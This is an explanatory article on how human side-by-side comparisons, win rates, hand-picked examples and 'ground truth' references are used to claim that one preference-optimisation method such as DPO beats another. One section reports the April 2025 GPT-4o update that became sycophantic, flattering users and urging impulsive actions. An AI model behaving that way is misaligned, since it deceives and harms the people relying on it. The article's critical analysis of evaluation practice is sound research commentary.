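# Side-by-side human comparisons as evidence that one preference-optimisation method beats another

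## What is compared when one alignment method is said to beat another

Preference optimisation trains a text or image model on records of which of two outputs people preferred. Developers use it late in a model's development, when a language model can already continue a text and an image model can already draw. They want outputs closer to what people would choose, such as clearer summaries, more helpful answers, and pictures that follow the request and look good. Researchers call this aligning the model with human preferences, and they have proposed many methods for it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes about a dozen variants of just one method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and new variants for image models were still appearing in the autumn of 2026.

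The usual evidence that a new method improves on older ones is a side-by-side comparison, in which someone judges two or more outputs for the same prompt, shown together. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), for instance, compares images from its own model with images from a DPO-trained model and from the model both started from. It reports a human evaluation in which its images came first on match to the prompt, realism, aesthetic quality and overall preference. How much this reveals about the two training methods depends on exactly what the raters saw and on several choices made beforehand.

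### Preference pairs

All these methods use preference pairs as training data. Each pair consists of a prompt, two outputs, and a label showing which output a person preferred.

To compare text outputs, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used summaries of forum posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man is nervous about his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day, and asks what to bring and what to do. One summary, written by the poster himself, mentions three years in a relationship and calls him "terrified". Another, from a model trained on human feedback, keeps the cycling, describes him as a bit nervous and excited, and ends by thanking the reader. A rater has to decide which conveys the post more faithfully to someone who will read only the summary. The first is shorter, the second has more of the detail, and two careful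 readers could easily choose differently. The summary the rater picks becomes the "chosen" output, and the other becomes the "rejected" one.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected image pairs for *Pick-a-Pic* through a web application. A user types a prompt, such as "A panda bear as a mad scientist", and the application shows two images. The user picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the process repeats until the user changes the prompt. According to *FestDPO* (2026), the second version of the dataset holds 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, an average of about fourteen pairs per prompt.

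Developers collect pairs of answers because, as Lambert says, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the one beside it, and that both may be wrong.

### Training on the pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO for language models. The method keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and adjusts the other copy so that chosen outputs gain probability relative to rejected ones. It does so by minimising this loss:

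$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen output and $y_l$ the rejected one; $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives output $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the reference model gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The logarithm of their ratio, $g(y)$, is positive if training has made $y$ more likely and negative if less likely. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference during training.

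Before training, the ratio equals 1 for both outputs and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the chosen output's ratio relative to the rejected one's. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further, so a model can lower this loss without becoming more likely to write what the raters chose.

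PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Rafailov and colleagues compared with DPO, needs a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. Developers first train this model to score chosen outputs above rejected ones. The language model then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarisers this way, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the same method for a conversational assistant. DPO needs no separate reward model, and in its basic form it trains on a fixed set of chosen and rejected pairs rather than on new outputs.

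Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the same goal that PPO pursues, high reward with little drift from the starting model. Because the two methods share a goal, somebody has to read their outputs to judge which produces better text. Lambert reads later comparisons as showing DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, though developers still use DPO and its relatives widely because they are simple.

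DPO has to be adapted for diffusion image models because the probability they assign to a finished picture is hard to compute. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the adapted version, Diffusion-DPO, instead uses how much better the trained model is than the reference model at removing noise from the chosen picture, and compares that improvement with the one for the rejected picture.

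### Seeds and temperature

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. The seed fixes the randomness, so running the same model with the same prompt, settings and seed gives the same picture again, and changing only the seed gives a different one.

A method can look good or bad on a given prompt by chance, depending on the random seed. Wang and colleagues generated five images per prompt for their automatic scoring and used the same seeds for every method. Sharing seeds removes one source of difference between the methods, but it does not make five images representative of the many each model could generate.

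The measured gap between two alignment methods can depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how the software picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the probabilities the model assigns. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1, using the language model GPT-4 as an automatic judge. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. At temperatures near 1, PPO's performance could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's declined less. Testing the same trained models only at temperature 1 would therefore have shown a wider gap.

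### Win rate

Those percentages are win rates. For two models $A$ and $B$, the win rate of $A$ over $B$ is

$$W(A,B)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim A(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim B(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\Pr(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

To read it from left to right: draw a prompt $x$ from the range of prompts $p$ that one cares about, let $A$ produce $y$ and $B$ produce $y'$, and take the probability that a rater from the relevant population prefers $y$. The average over all such draws is the win rate, and 50% means that neither model has the advantage. A study cannot observe this quantity. It estimates it by counting:

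$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\text{wins}}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}}$$

A method's win rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose raters prefer $A$ in 45 comparisons, prefer $B$ in 35, and call 20 ties. $A$'s win rate is 56% if ties are left out, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 45% if $A$'s wins are divided by all 100 comparisons. A hasty reader could take the last figure to mean that $A$ lost.

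The field settled on win rate largely because it had no better measure. In one experiment Rafailov and colleagues could measure success directly, because the task was to write positive film reviews and a sentiment classifier defined what counted as positive. Summaries and conversations have no comparable measure of success. Automatic scores have also performed poorly. Stiennon and colleagues cite a line of work criticising ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a reference summary, for correlating poorly with human judgement. For images, Kirstain and colleagues had people rank the outputs of nine model configurations. The human results had a correlation of −0.900 with those of FID, then the main automatic measure of image quality, which means FID tended to favour the configurations that people liked less.

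Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, set two conditions that any score for a model must satisfy if preference data are the only evidence available. Preference-consistency requires that, for a single prompt with one output from the model and one from its opponent, the score rises with the probability that people prefer the model's output. Prevalence-consistency requires the score to weight cases by how often they occur. If a model behaves like model 1 70% of the time and like model 2 the other 30%, its score must be 0.7 times model 1's score plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

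Any model, including the opponent, is a mixture of single outputs, and any range of prompts is a mixture of single prompts. Prevalence-consistency therefore requires the overall score to be an average over single match-ups, each weighted by how often it occurs, and preference-consistency determines what is averaged. The result is win rate, or a close relative that applies an increasing function $h$ to each preference probability before averaging. A model that produces only dispreferred answers could score well if the score lacked preference-consistency, and a score without prevalence-consistency could rest on outputs that the model hardly ever produces. The DPO loss meets neither condition, and Zhang and Ranganath show that it can improve while the win rate falls, which is a good reason to judge outputs rather than training curves.

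The choice of $h$ can change which model ranks higher. Suppose people prefer one model's output to the opponent's with probability 60% on every prompt, and another model's with probability 95% on half the prompts and 20% on the rest. Plain win rate favours the first model, 60% to 57.5%. Averaging the log-odds, which is also permitted, favours the second, 0.78 to 0.41. The theorem does not determine which model is better. It also leaves the choice of prompts and opponent to whoever runs the study, and it assumes that no other evidence is available, such as a check on whether an answer is true.

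A win rate is also specific to a particular opponent. Suppose raters prefer $A$ to $B$ 60% of the time and $B$ to $C$ 70% of the time. DPO and many reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every output has a hidden quality score and only the difference between two scores matters. Under that model, raters should prefer $A$ to $C$ about 78% of the time. Real raters may not fit the model, as Zhang and Ranganath point out, so two methods' results against a common third opponent do not strictly determine how they would compare directly.

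### From preferred outputs to a better method

A paper might report that raters preferred method A's output to method B's in 58 of 100 comparisons, and conclude that A is the better method. This reasoning involves three claims, each broader than the one before.

The smallest claim is that these raters, looking at these outputs, chose method A's more often. Barring clerical error, this is true, although the raters may have responded to something other than what was intended, such as length, polish or which output came first.

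The paper then infers from this result that, of the two checkpoints, raters of this kind prefer the outputs of A's on prompts of this kind. That inference fails if the authors picked the prompts or seeds after seeing the results, or if 58 out of 100 was luck. It is weaker when the hundred judgements come from four people or cover ten prompts, since judgements that share a rater or a prompt tend to agree and so carry less information than a hundred independent ones. A result from the authors' fellow students on short forum posts may also not extend to other readers and tasks.

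The last step, which papers discuss least, is to infer from a comparison of checkpoints that one method is better. A checkpoint depends on the method, but also on the starting model, the dataset, the tuning choices and the chance events of one training run. The inventors of A may have tuned A much more than B. Often they have not trained B at all. Wang and colleagues used the official released checkpoints for four of their five main rivals and trained only the fifth. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means that the two sides of a comparison can differ in more than the formula under test. Lambert considers the choice among DPO-like algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data. If he is right, a modest mismatch in either could outweigh the effect that the comparison is supposed to detect. Even a sound result would only establish that people prefer A's outputs,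 not that those outputs are more accurate.

The evidence for the first of these claims takes three forms. Researchers may display examples for readers to judge, which gives no estimate of how often one method wins. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, shows images from five models on four fixed prompts. Researchers may also compare each method's output with a reference answer from the dataset, which is where the 61% and 57% above come from. This estimates how each method fares against the reference answer. Only the third form, in which a panel votes directly between the two methods, estimates $W(A,B)$. The volunteers whom Rafailov and colleagues recruited for such a vote preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements.

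## Hand-picked examples in figures and tables

The most common way to support a new method is to print a few of its outputs next to a rival's and let the reader judge. In image research, the reader is often the only person who judges them. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reviewed 37 papers from the main computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022 and found that 17 used only automatic scores.

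### What the displays disclose

The 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues is typical. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, trains on whole lists of images scored by a reward model, instead of on pairs. One figure shows its images, labelled "Ours", beside those from SDXL, a public image model, and three rival methods, Diffusion-DPO, MaPO and InPO. Neither the caption nor the text gives a rule for choosing the prompts or seeds. The team had generated 24,160 images per model from 4,832 prompts for automatic scoring, so they had many to choose from. In another caption, they call the examples "representative" without explaining how they established that. In a third, they write that the new model "often shows better prompt adherence", but a handful of pictures cannot support a claim about frequency.

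*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) has several grids of the same kind, again with captions that only list the columns.

Wang and colleagues also print a gallery that readers can compare with measured success rates. Its twelve prompts come from GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. Three of the prompts ask for two objects in two different colours, such as "a photo of a green cup and a red pizza". The model that made the gallery succeeds on that task 13.25% of the time. If each prompt got one random image with that chance of success, all three pictures would be right about once in 430 tries. Choosing the best of four images for each prompt would raise this to about one in twelve. Three correct pictures in a gallery would therefore not show a reader that the model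 usually gets such prompts wrong.

For text, Rafailov and colleagues print three forum posts in an appendix, each with a summary by DPO, a summary by PPO and GPT-4's verdict. The posts are from a teenager leaving for university who wants to make things up to their parents, a man who cannot sleep because he is about to propose, and somebody who has found a low-calorie pasta and suspects it is too good to be true. GPT-4 prefers DPO's summary in all three cases. The first verdict is easy to understand because PPO's summary includes the question of how to make the parents happy after university twice. The pasta verdict is more doubtful. GPT-4 praised DPO's summary for not assuming that the poster wants to lose weight, but the post comes from a forum called "loseit".

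Rafailov and colleagues give no rule for choosing these three posts, although they say in the same appendix that they drew the comparisons for their human vote at random. On the comparisons in that vote, GPT-4 preferred DPO only 47% or 54% of the time, depending on the wording of its instructions. At those rates, DPO would win on all three randomly chosen posts between 10% and 16% of the time. The reader can't tell whether the three verdicts came from luck or hand-picking. Unlike GPT-4, the reader also sees which method wrote each summary.

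### The arithmetic of selection

If two methods are equally good, each has an even chance of winning any comparison. The chance that method $A$ wins on all of six randomly chosen prompts is then 1 in $2^6 = 64$. But an author who has run both methods on 100 prompts will have about fifty that favour $A$, and can choose six of those for a figure.

Choosing seeds adds to this freedom. Call two images a seed pair if the two models made them from the same prompt and the same seed. With four seed pairs per prompt, and a coin toss for each, at least one pair favours $A$ on $1-(1/2)^4$ of prompts, or 94%. The same sums for other win rates look like this:

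| True win rate of $A$ | Chance that six random prompts all favour $A$ | Favourable prompts in 100, one seed pair each | Prompts in 100 with a favourable pair among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 8.5 | 70 | 99 |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | 50 | 94 |
| 30% | 1 in 1,372 | 30 | 76 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 34 |

In a comparison on 100 prompts, a method that loses 70% of the time still wins about 30 times, and its paper can show any of those wins. With four seed pairs per prompt, even a method that loses 90% of the time could have enough wins to fill five figures of six prompts each without repeating a prompt.

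A display of examples is stronger evidence for $A$ the more likely it is if $A$ is better than if it is not. Six wins on six random prompts are 7.5 times as likely when $A$ wins 70% of the time as when the methods are equal, so they are some evidence that $A$ is better. If the author picked the prompts, the display can show six wins in both cases, so it is almost no evidence for one over the other. It rules out only that $A$ hardly ever wins.

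The gap between two methods is often small enough that hand-picked examples can make the weaker one look better. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which raters compared images made from the same prompt and seed. On overall preference, raters favoured the new method in 42.9% of judgements and Diffusion-DPO in 36.0%. Someone who wanted to show Diffusion-DPO ahead could have picked examples from more than a third of the judgements.

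The last column of the table assumes that a method's chance of winning is the same on every prompt, which is not true in practice. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared picking among seeds from an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with training the model further by reinforcement learning. An image counted as correct if two automatic judges both passed it. By that measure, a single image was correct on 41.2% of 398 prompts for the starting model and 68.0% for the trained version. People then looked for a correct image among several from the starting model. On prompts that did not ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another, they found one among the first three images 76.2% of the time, while a single image from the trained version was correct 75.9% of the time. On prompts that did ask for a position, they found one among eight images only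 51.9% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a single image from the trained version.

So on four fifths of these prompts, choosing among three images can hide the whole advantage of training, but on the rest no plausible amount of seed-picking would hide it. Bhatnagar cautions that one person judged the starting model's images one after another, which may have favoured that model a little. That bias would be much too small to explain the difference between the two groups of prompts.

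### The same trick with whole datasets

Hand-picking results can mislead even when each one is an exact measurement on a full test set. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, using a collection of datasets for testing methods that classify sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats. A simple standard method gives each new sequence the label of the most similar sequence in the training data. Dau and colleagues wrote a mock report in which a similarity measure called "FQT" beat the standard measure on all twenty datasets in the table, cutting the error rate on one from 14.8% to 8.0%.

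First Quarter Truncation (FQT) discards the first quarter of every sequence and applies the standard measure to the rest. If a win means cutting the error rate by at least one percentage point, FQT won on 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive and lost or drew on the other 66. One of the twenty datasets in the mock report improved by only 0.8 points, so it doesn't count as a win. The losses were mostly larger than the wins, and accuracy fell by 23 points on a dataset of medical images.

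Dau and colleagues complain that an outsider cannot tell whether a reported subset was hand-picked, though they do not accuse anyone of hand-picking. They reject lack of space as an excuse, because a single scatter plot can hold all 85 results. They do accept the reason given in one paper for using 17 datasets, which was that its algorithm was slow and those datasets were small. That reason is unrelated to which method wins, and a reader can check it. An author who prints six pictures could meet the same standard with one sentence explaining how they chose the six.

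### What examples can establish

A hand-picked example can still show that something is possible. Rafailov and colleagues tried a method called unlikelihood training, which simply raises the probability of chosen outputs and lowers that of rejected ones. They print its outputs for two forum posts, which are mostly the word "when" repeated. Readers can see from these that the method can collapse, and what the collapse looks like, without knowing how the examples were selected. They do have to take the researchers' word that such output was typical, which was the reason given for leaving the method out of the summary and dialogue comparisons.

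Examples can also show what kind of failure lies behind a number. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows images from successive stages of Diffusion-DPO training that drift towards oversaturated colours and distorted shapes. The loss can keep improving while this happens, since it depends only on the gap between chosen and rejected images. The paper proposes a remedy for this fault, so its examples are no guide to how often the fault occurs.

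Perhaps the best reason to look at individual examples is that they can reveal faults an automatic score misses. One of Bhatnagar's figures includes an image that people judged wrong but that a vision-language model, acting as automatic judge, had passed. Another vision-language model had picked it as the best of sixteen images the starting model produced for the prompt. A count of human labels shows how common the problem was. The judge passed 34.7% of the wrong images selected in this way, against 18.8% of the trained version's wrong images. As a result, the judge's scores showed no gap between the two approaches, while the human labels showed one of 5.5 points.

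Even randomly chosen examples that don't show a fault are weak evidence that the method lacks it. If a fault affects one output in a hundred, six random outputs will not include it 94% of the time. A reader would need about 300 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a well-documented case in which people noticed something that measurements had not detected. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. The updated model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

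Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. In such trials it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, patterns of use, and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Experienced staff also spend time talking to each new model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automatic evaluations and user trials override the vibe checks.

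The testers did not identify the fault, so this is not clear evidence that looking at outputs works better than counting preferences. They were worried about tone and style, and OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. They also held their own long conversations with the model and were looking for problems, whereas the reader of a figure sees only what somebody with a method to promote decided to show.

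The story also has a selection problem. The public knows about these testers' doubts because the release went wrong. OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine, and without that number nobody can work out how reliable such a feeling is. The episode does show that an update can do well in user trials and automatic evaluations and still have a serious fault, and that a vague impression can be a reason to investigate before release. OpenAI drew roughly this conclusion and committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, so that the next suspicion of this kind can be checked against a measurement.

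### Remedies

Drawing the displayed prompts at random is the most direct way to avoid hand-picking and takes no extra work, but it produces rather weak evidence. If $A$'s true win rate is 60%, $A$ will be ahead on six random prompts 54% of the time, level 28% of the time and behind 18% of the time. An author whose method is truly better therefore has an almost one in five chance of printing a figure in which it loses, which helps explain why random samples are rare. The figure needs a win rate from a larger sample beside it.

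Fixed seeds address part of the problem. *Enhancing Creative Generation on Stable Diffusion-based Models* (2025) includes "uncurated samples" made with seeds 0 to 11 for some models and 0 to 17 for others. Using consecutive seeds from zero leaves an author little room to pick favourable ones, though the author can still choose the prompts and settings. A single stated seed is much less reassuring. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which deals with explanations of how an input would have to change for a model to decide differently, points out that an author may have tried many seeds and disclosed a favourable one. Rerunning the code with that seed would reproduce the result perfectly. The result wouldn't look odd either, because in the paper's experiments changing the seed often made more difference than cherry-picking did.

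If authors publish every output, readers can draw their own samples. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) reports that relatively few authors had done so and that no purpose-built tools existed for browsing such collections. The researchers who took part in its user study inspected only hundreds of images from models that often produce hundreds of thousands, and they assumed that authors "cherry-pick" the images they print. Released checkpoints partly substitute for a full set of outputs. Wang and colleagues provide theirs, so readers with the right hardware can try their own prompts.

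Printing failures beside successes is more informative than printing only successes, but it can still mislead readers about how often each occurs. Rafailov and colleagues show four dialogue answers from DPO, two that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's answer and two that it did not. Bhatnagar shows one prompt that only the trained version got right and one that only the starting model's selected image got right. A reader might conclude that the two did equally well, but Bhatnagar prevents this by also reporting the counts from the full check. People gave the two images different verdicts on 96 prompts, and the trained version was the correct one on 59 of them.

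*Phantom Evidence* (2026), on how generative AI produces false positives in science, asks for more than any of these. It wants researchers to provide an auditable record of everything they ran and the rule they used to select what to report. The main obstacle it identifies is that an author who honestly reports many attempts may fare worse in review than a competitor who doesn't disclose theirs, so journals would have to stop treating such disclosure as a fault.

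## Comparisons with a reference answer labelled "ground truth"

When researchers count wins against reference answers over a whole test set, they can no longer pick the examples, because the dataset supplies both the prompts and the reference answers. The win rate then depends heavily on how good those answers are. Researchers often call them the "ground truth", which suggests that they are known to be correct. Rafailov and colleagues use the term for three different things in the DPO paper, and only one of them is true by construction.

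### Three meanings of the term

In the film-review experiment, the ground truth is the sentiment classifier. Rafailov and colleagues had a language model continue 25,000 review openings four times each, and used the classifier's scores to choose the preferred continuation in each pair. They then measured DPO and PPO by the same scores. The classifier may misread sarcasm, but its scores are still the correct measure here because the task is defined as scoring highly on it.

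In the summarisation experiments, the ground truth is a summary that comes with the dataset. Reddit users summarised their own posts, and the news summaries come from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of articles with short summaries. These summaries can still be inaccurate or incomplete, even though people wrote them.

In the dialogue experiment, the ground truth is the one an annotator preferred of two replies written by a language model. The conversations come from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

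Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is unknown in their last two experiments, but they still label the reference summaries and dialogue replies "ground truth" in their tables.

### Four verdicts on dialogue replies

In the four dialogue examples printed in the DPO paper, GPT-4 judges which reply is more helpful. In one, a user asks what 7 plus 2 is. The reference answer is 11, while the DPO model answers nine and then rambles about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method" for memorising numbers. GPT-4 chooses the reference and calls it correct. Rafailov and colleagues point out this mistake in their caption, but the comparison still counts as a loss for DPO in a win rate. A judge could reasonably mark DPO down for rambling, but GPT-4 also got the sum wrong, so the loss reflects the judge's error more than the model's.

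Another user asks for the home address of Hyatt heir J.B. Pritzker. The reference reply gives no address and instead discusses his investments and his family's Colorado ranch. DPO refuses on privacy grounds and tells the user to stop. GPT-4 prefers the refusal, although its instructions mention only helpfulness. The paper does not print the reply the annotator rejected, which may have been worse than the reference. DPO's win shows that its reply fits the standard of conduct GPT-4 applies, but not that DPO learned the annotators' preferences well from its training data.

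The third user asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. In the reference answer, the assistant doubts that it can write an essay and asks what the main points are. DPO produces a long paragraph that dates the movement from the 1950s to the 1980s, then offers to write the essay and reaches the length limit. GPT-4 prefers DPO's answer for its detail, but the reference answer is easy to beat because it hardly attempts the task.

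GPT-4's preference is easiest to defend on the question of what brought the United States into the Second World War. The reference answer names the attack on Pearl Harbor, while DPO's answer describes a "coalition of the willing" that had nothing to do with that war. Even here, the reference wrongly places the attack a month before the country officially entered the war. Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack.

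A win rate adds up verdicts like these, so it mixes accuracy, effort, willingness to refuse and mistakes by the judge. Readers cannot tell from the final percentage how much each contributed.

### Wrong labels and poor replies

Audits of the Anthropic data suggest that bad references are common, though their estimates differ. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched the data's 8,552 test pairs for labels that clash with those of similar conversations. They flagged 450 pairs and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check each one alongside its most contradictory neighbour. This check confirmed 191 errors. In one, a user who has had a few drinks claims to be fit to drive, and the annotator preferred a reply that suggests trying to drive as a test over one that recommends the bus or an Uber.

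Gemini also flagged errors in 18.4% of randomly chosen records. That figure rests on a model's judgements, not new human labels, and models differ in strictness. When two other models reviewed the same pairs, all three agreed on only 48% of them and confirmed just 38 errors together. The share of plain mistakes could therefore be well below 18.4%. The rate may also differ for single-turn conversations, the only part of this test set that Rafailov and colleagues used.

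A label can also be correct even though the preferred reply is bad. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 preferred replies from the "harmless" part of the data, where users had tried to provoke the model. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused or explained the harm. They judged another 44.5% harmless only because the model failed to give a proper answer, and 43.7% harmful. Annotators for this part only had to say which of two replies was more harmful, so when both were harmful, a correct label still made a harmful reply the reference.

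*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Its automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated 6.6% of preferred replies unsafe in 49,388 pairs from the Anthropic data. The judge was different and the mix of conversations may have been too, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. The judge also rated 87.2% of the rejected replies safe, which suggests that annotators often rejected a reply for being less helpful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose labels mark the safer of two replies, GPT-4o-mini rated 82.2% of the preferred replies unsafe.

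Using the better of two replies as the opponent also changes what counts as a good win rate. Suppose one model wrote both replies in the dataset, and the same model now writes a third. If the judge shares the annotators' taste, each of the three is equally likely to be the best, so the new reply should beat the preferred one about 33% of the time. A model that scores 50% is therefore better than the model that wrote the dataset's replies.

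Wrong labels raise this baseline, because the reference answer is then the worse of the two old replies, which the new reply beats two thirds of the time. With 18.4% of labels wrong, the unimproved model would score about 39%. In practice the two old replies sometimes came from different models, which makes the baseline hard to calculate, but readers should not assume it is 50%.

### How good the reference summaries are

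Stiennon and colleagues had used win rates against the Reddit posters' own summaries before the DPO paper did. People preferred the summaries of their smaller model, trained on human feedback, to the posters' 61% of the time. A model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate such summaries managed 43%. (The 61% matches DPO's figure by coincidence, since the models and judges were different.)

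Beating the posters' summaries is a modest achievement. When Stiennon and colleagues also had people rate single summaries from 1 to 7, the posters' summaries got the top mark 23% of the time and the larger feedback-trained model's got it 45% of the time. Part of the models' advantage came from their tendency to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their win rates against the posters by about five percentage points.

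The reference summaries for news articles look weaker still. Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to its CNN/DailyMail reference. *References Matter* (2025) notes complaints that these references contain extraneous facts and mentions of other articles. The paper scored them by their word overlap with ten crowdworker summaries of the same article. With one exception, they scored lower than the output of every summarisation model in the comparison. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites ratings in which summaries by large language models averaged 4.5 out of 5 and the original references 3.6.

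Poor references can even reverse a ranking. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of how faithful each model's summaries were. It used XSum, another news dataset, whose references often contain claims the article does not support. With those references, the models that people rated higher tended to get lower ROUGE scores. When freelance writers' summaries were the references instead, the relationship became positive. A bad reference distorts ROUGE more than it distorts a side-by-side comparison, where a judge can prefer the other summary.

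These findings complicate the DPO paper's results. Against the Reddit references, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. Rafailov and colleagues then tested the same models on news articles, which neither had trained on, again with GPT-4 as the judge. At temperature 0, both lost to the CNN/DailyMail references, with DPO winning 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%.

The fall from 61% to 36% may be due to the move to unfamiliar text, but the reference summaries changed too. Human raters in other studies rated these references poorly, so either the models' news summaries were poor or GPT-4 rated the references more highly than people do. Showing the same summaries to human raters would help to separate the two explanations.

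### Photographs as references

For images, the natural reference is the photograph that a caption describes. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* tested photographs in this role with 1,000 captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. Raters scored each image by itself from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between two. These are the results for the photographs and for two of the four models:

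| | Fidelity (human) | Match to caption (human) | CLIPScore (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 4.49 | 4.78 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 | 0.82 |

CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its caption, ranked LAFITE, Stable Diffusion and the real photographs in exactly the opposite order to the human raters. LAFITE was trained on a closely related measure, which probably explains its high score. Stable Diffusion was not, yet it still scored slightly higher than the photographs. An author who relied on CLIPScore could have concluded that generated images match their captions better than real ones do.

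The photographs are a good check on CLIPScore, but they have an advantage with human raters. Raters judged fidelity by whether an image looked AI-generated or real. A photograph is real by definition, just as a high classifier score is success by definition in the film-review experiment. The photographs' average of 4.49 shows that raters did not always recognise them as real. The photographs also had an advantage on the caption question, because people wrote the COCO captions to describe them, while the models had to generate images from the captions.

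Neither question measures which picture people prefer. A model trained on human preferences may learn a polished, painterly style that users like but nobody would mistake for a photograph. It would then lose to the reference on fidelity even though its training had worked as intended. There are also no photographs for many prompts, such as the panda as a mad scientist.

### From two win rates to a direct comparison

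A reader who sees 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO will probably conclude that DPO would beat PPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two rates do determine the direct result. Convert each win rate $W$ into odds, $o = W/(1-W)$, and then

$$\Pr(\text{DPO} \succ \text{PPO}) = \frac{o_{\text{DPO}}}{o_{\text{DPO}}+o_{\text{PPO}}} = \frac{1.56}{1.56+1.33} \approx 54\%$$

The same calculation for the news articles gives about 62%. For the Reddit posts, the prediction happens to fit the 54% that Rafailov and colleagues got from GPT-4 in the direct comparison when they used the same instructions as in the comparisons with references, but not the 47% they got with simpler instructions.

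The fit was not guaranteed, because Bradley–Terry gives each output one quality score, and a win rate averages over many prompts on which the methods may do well or badly together. Imagine a judge with a consistent order of preference on every one of 100 prompts:

| Number of prompts | Judge's order, best first | Winner of a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | B, A, reference | B |
| 4 | A, reference, B | A |
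| 39 | reference, B, A | B |

Method A could beat the reference on 61 of 100 prompts and method B on 57, even though B beats A on 96. This could happen if B writes slightly better summaries than A on almost every post but makes a bad mistake on four. Depending on how the two methods and the reference rank on each prompt, the same 61 and 57 wins are compatible with any direct win rate for A from 4% to 100%. A case this extreme is unlikely in practice, but the two percentages alone do not rule it out.

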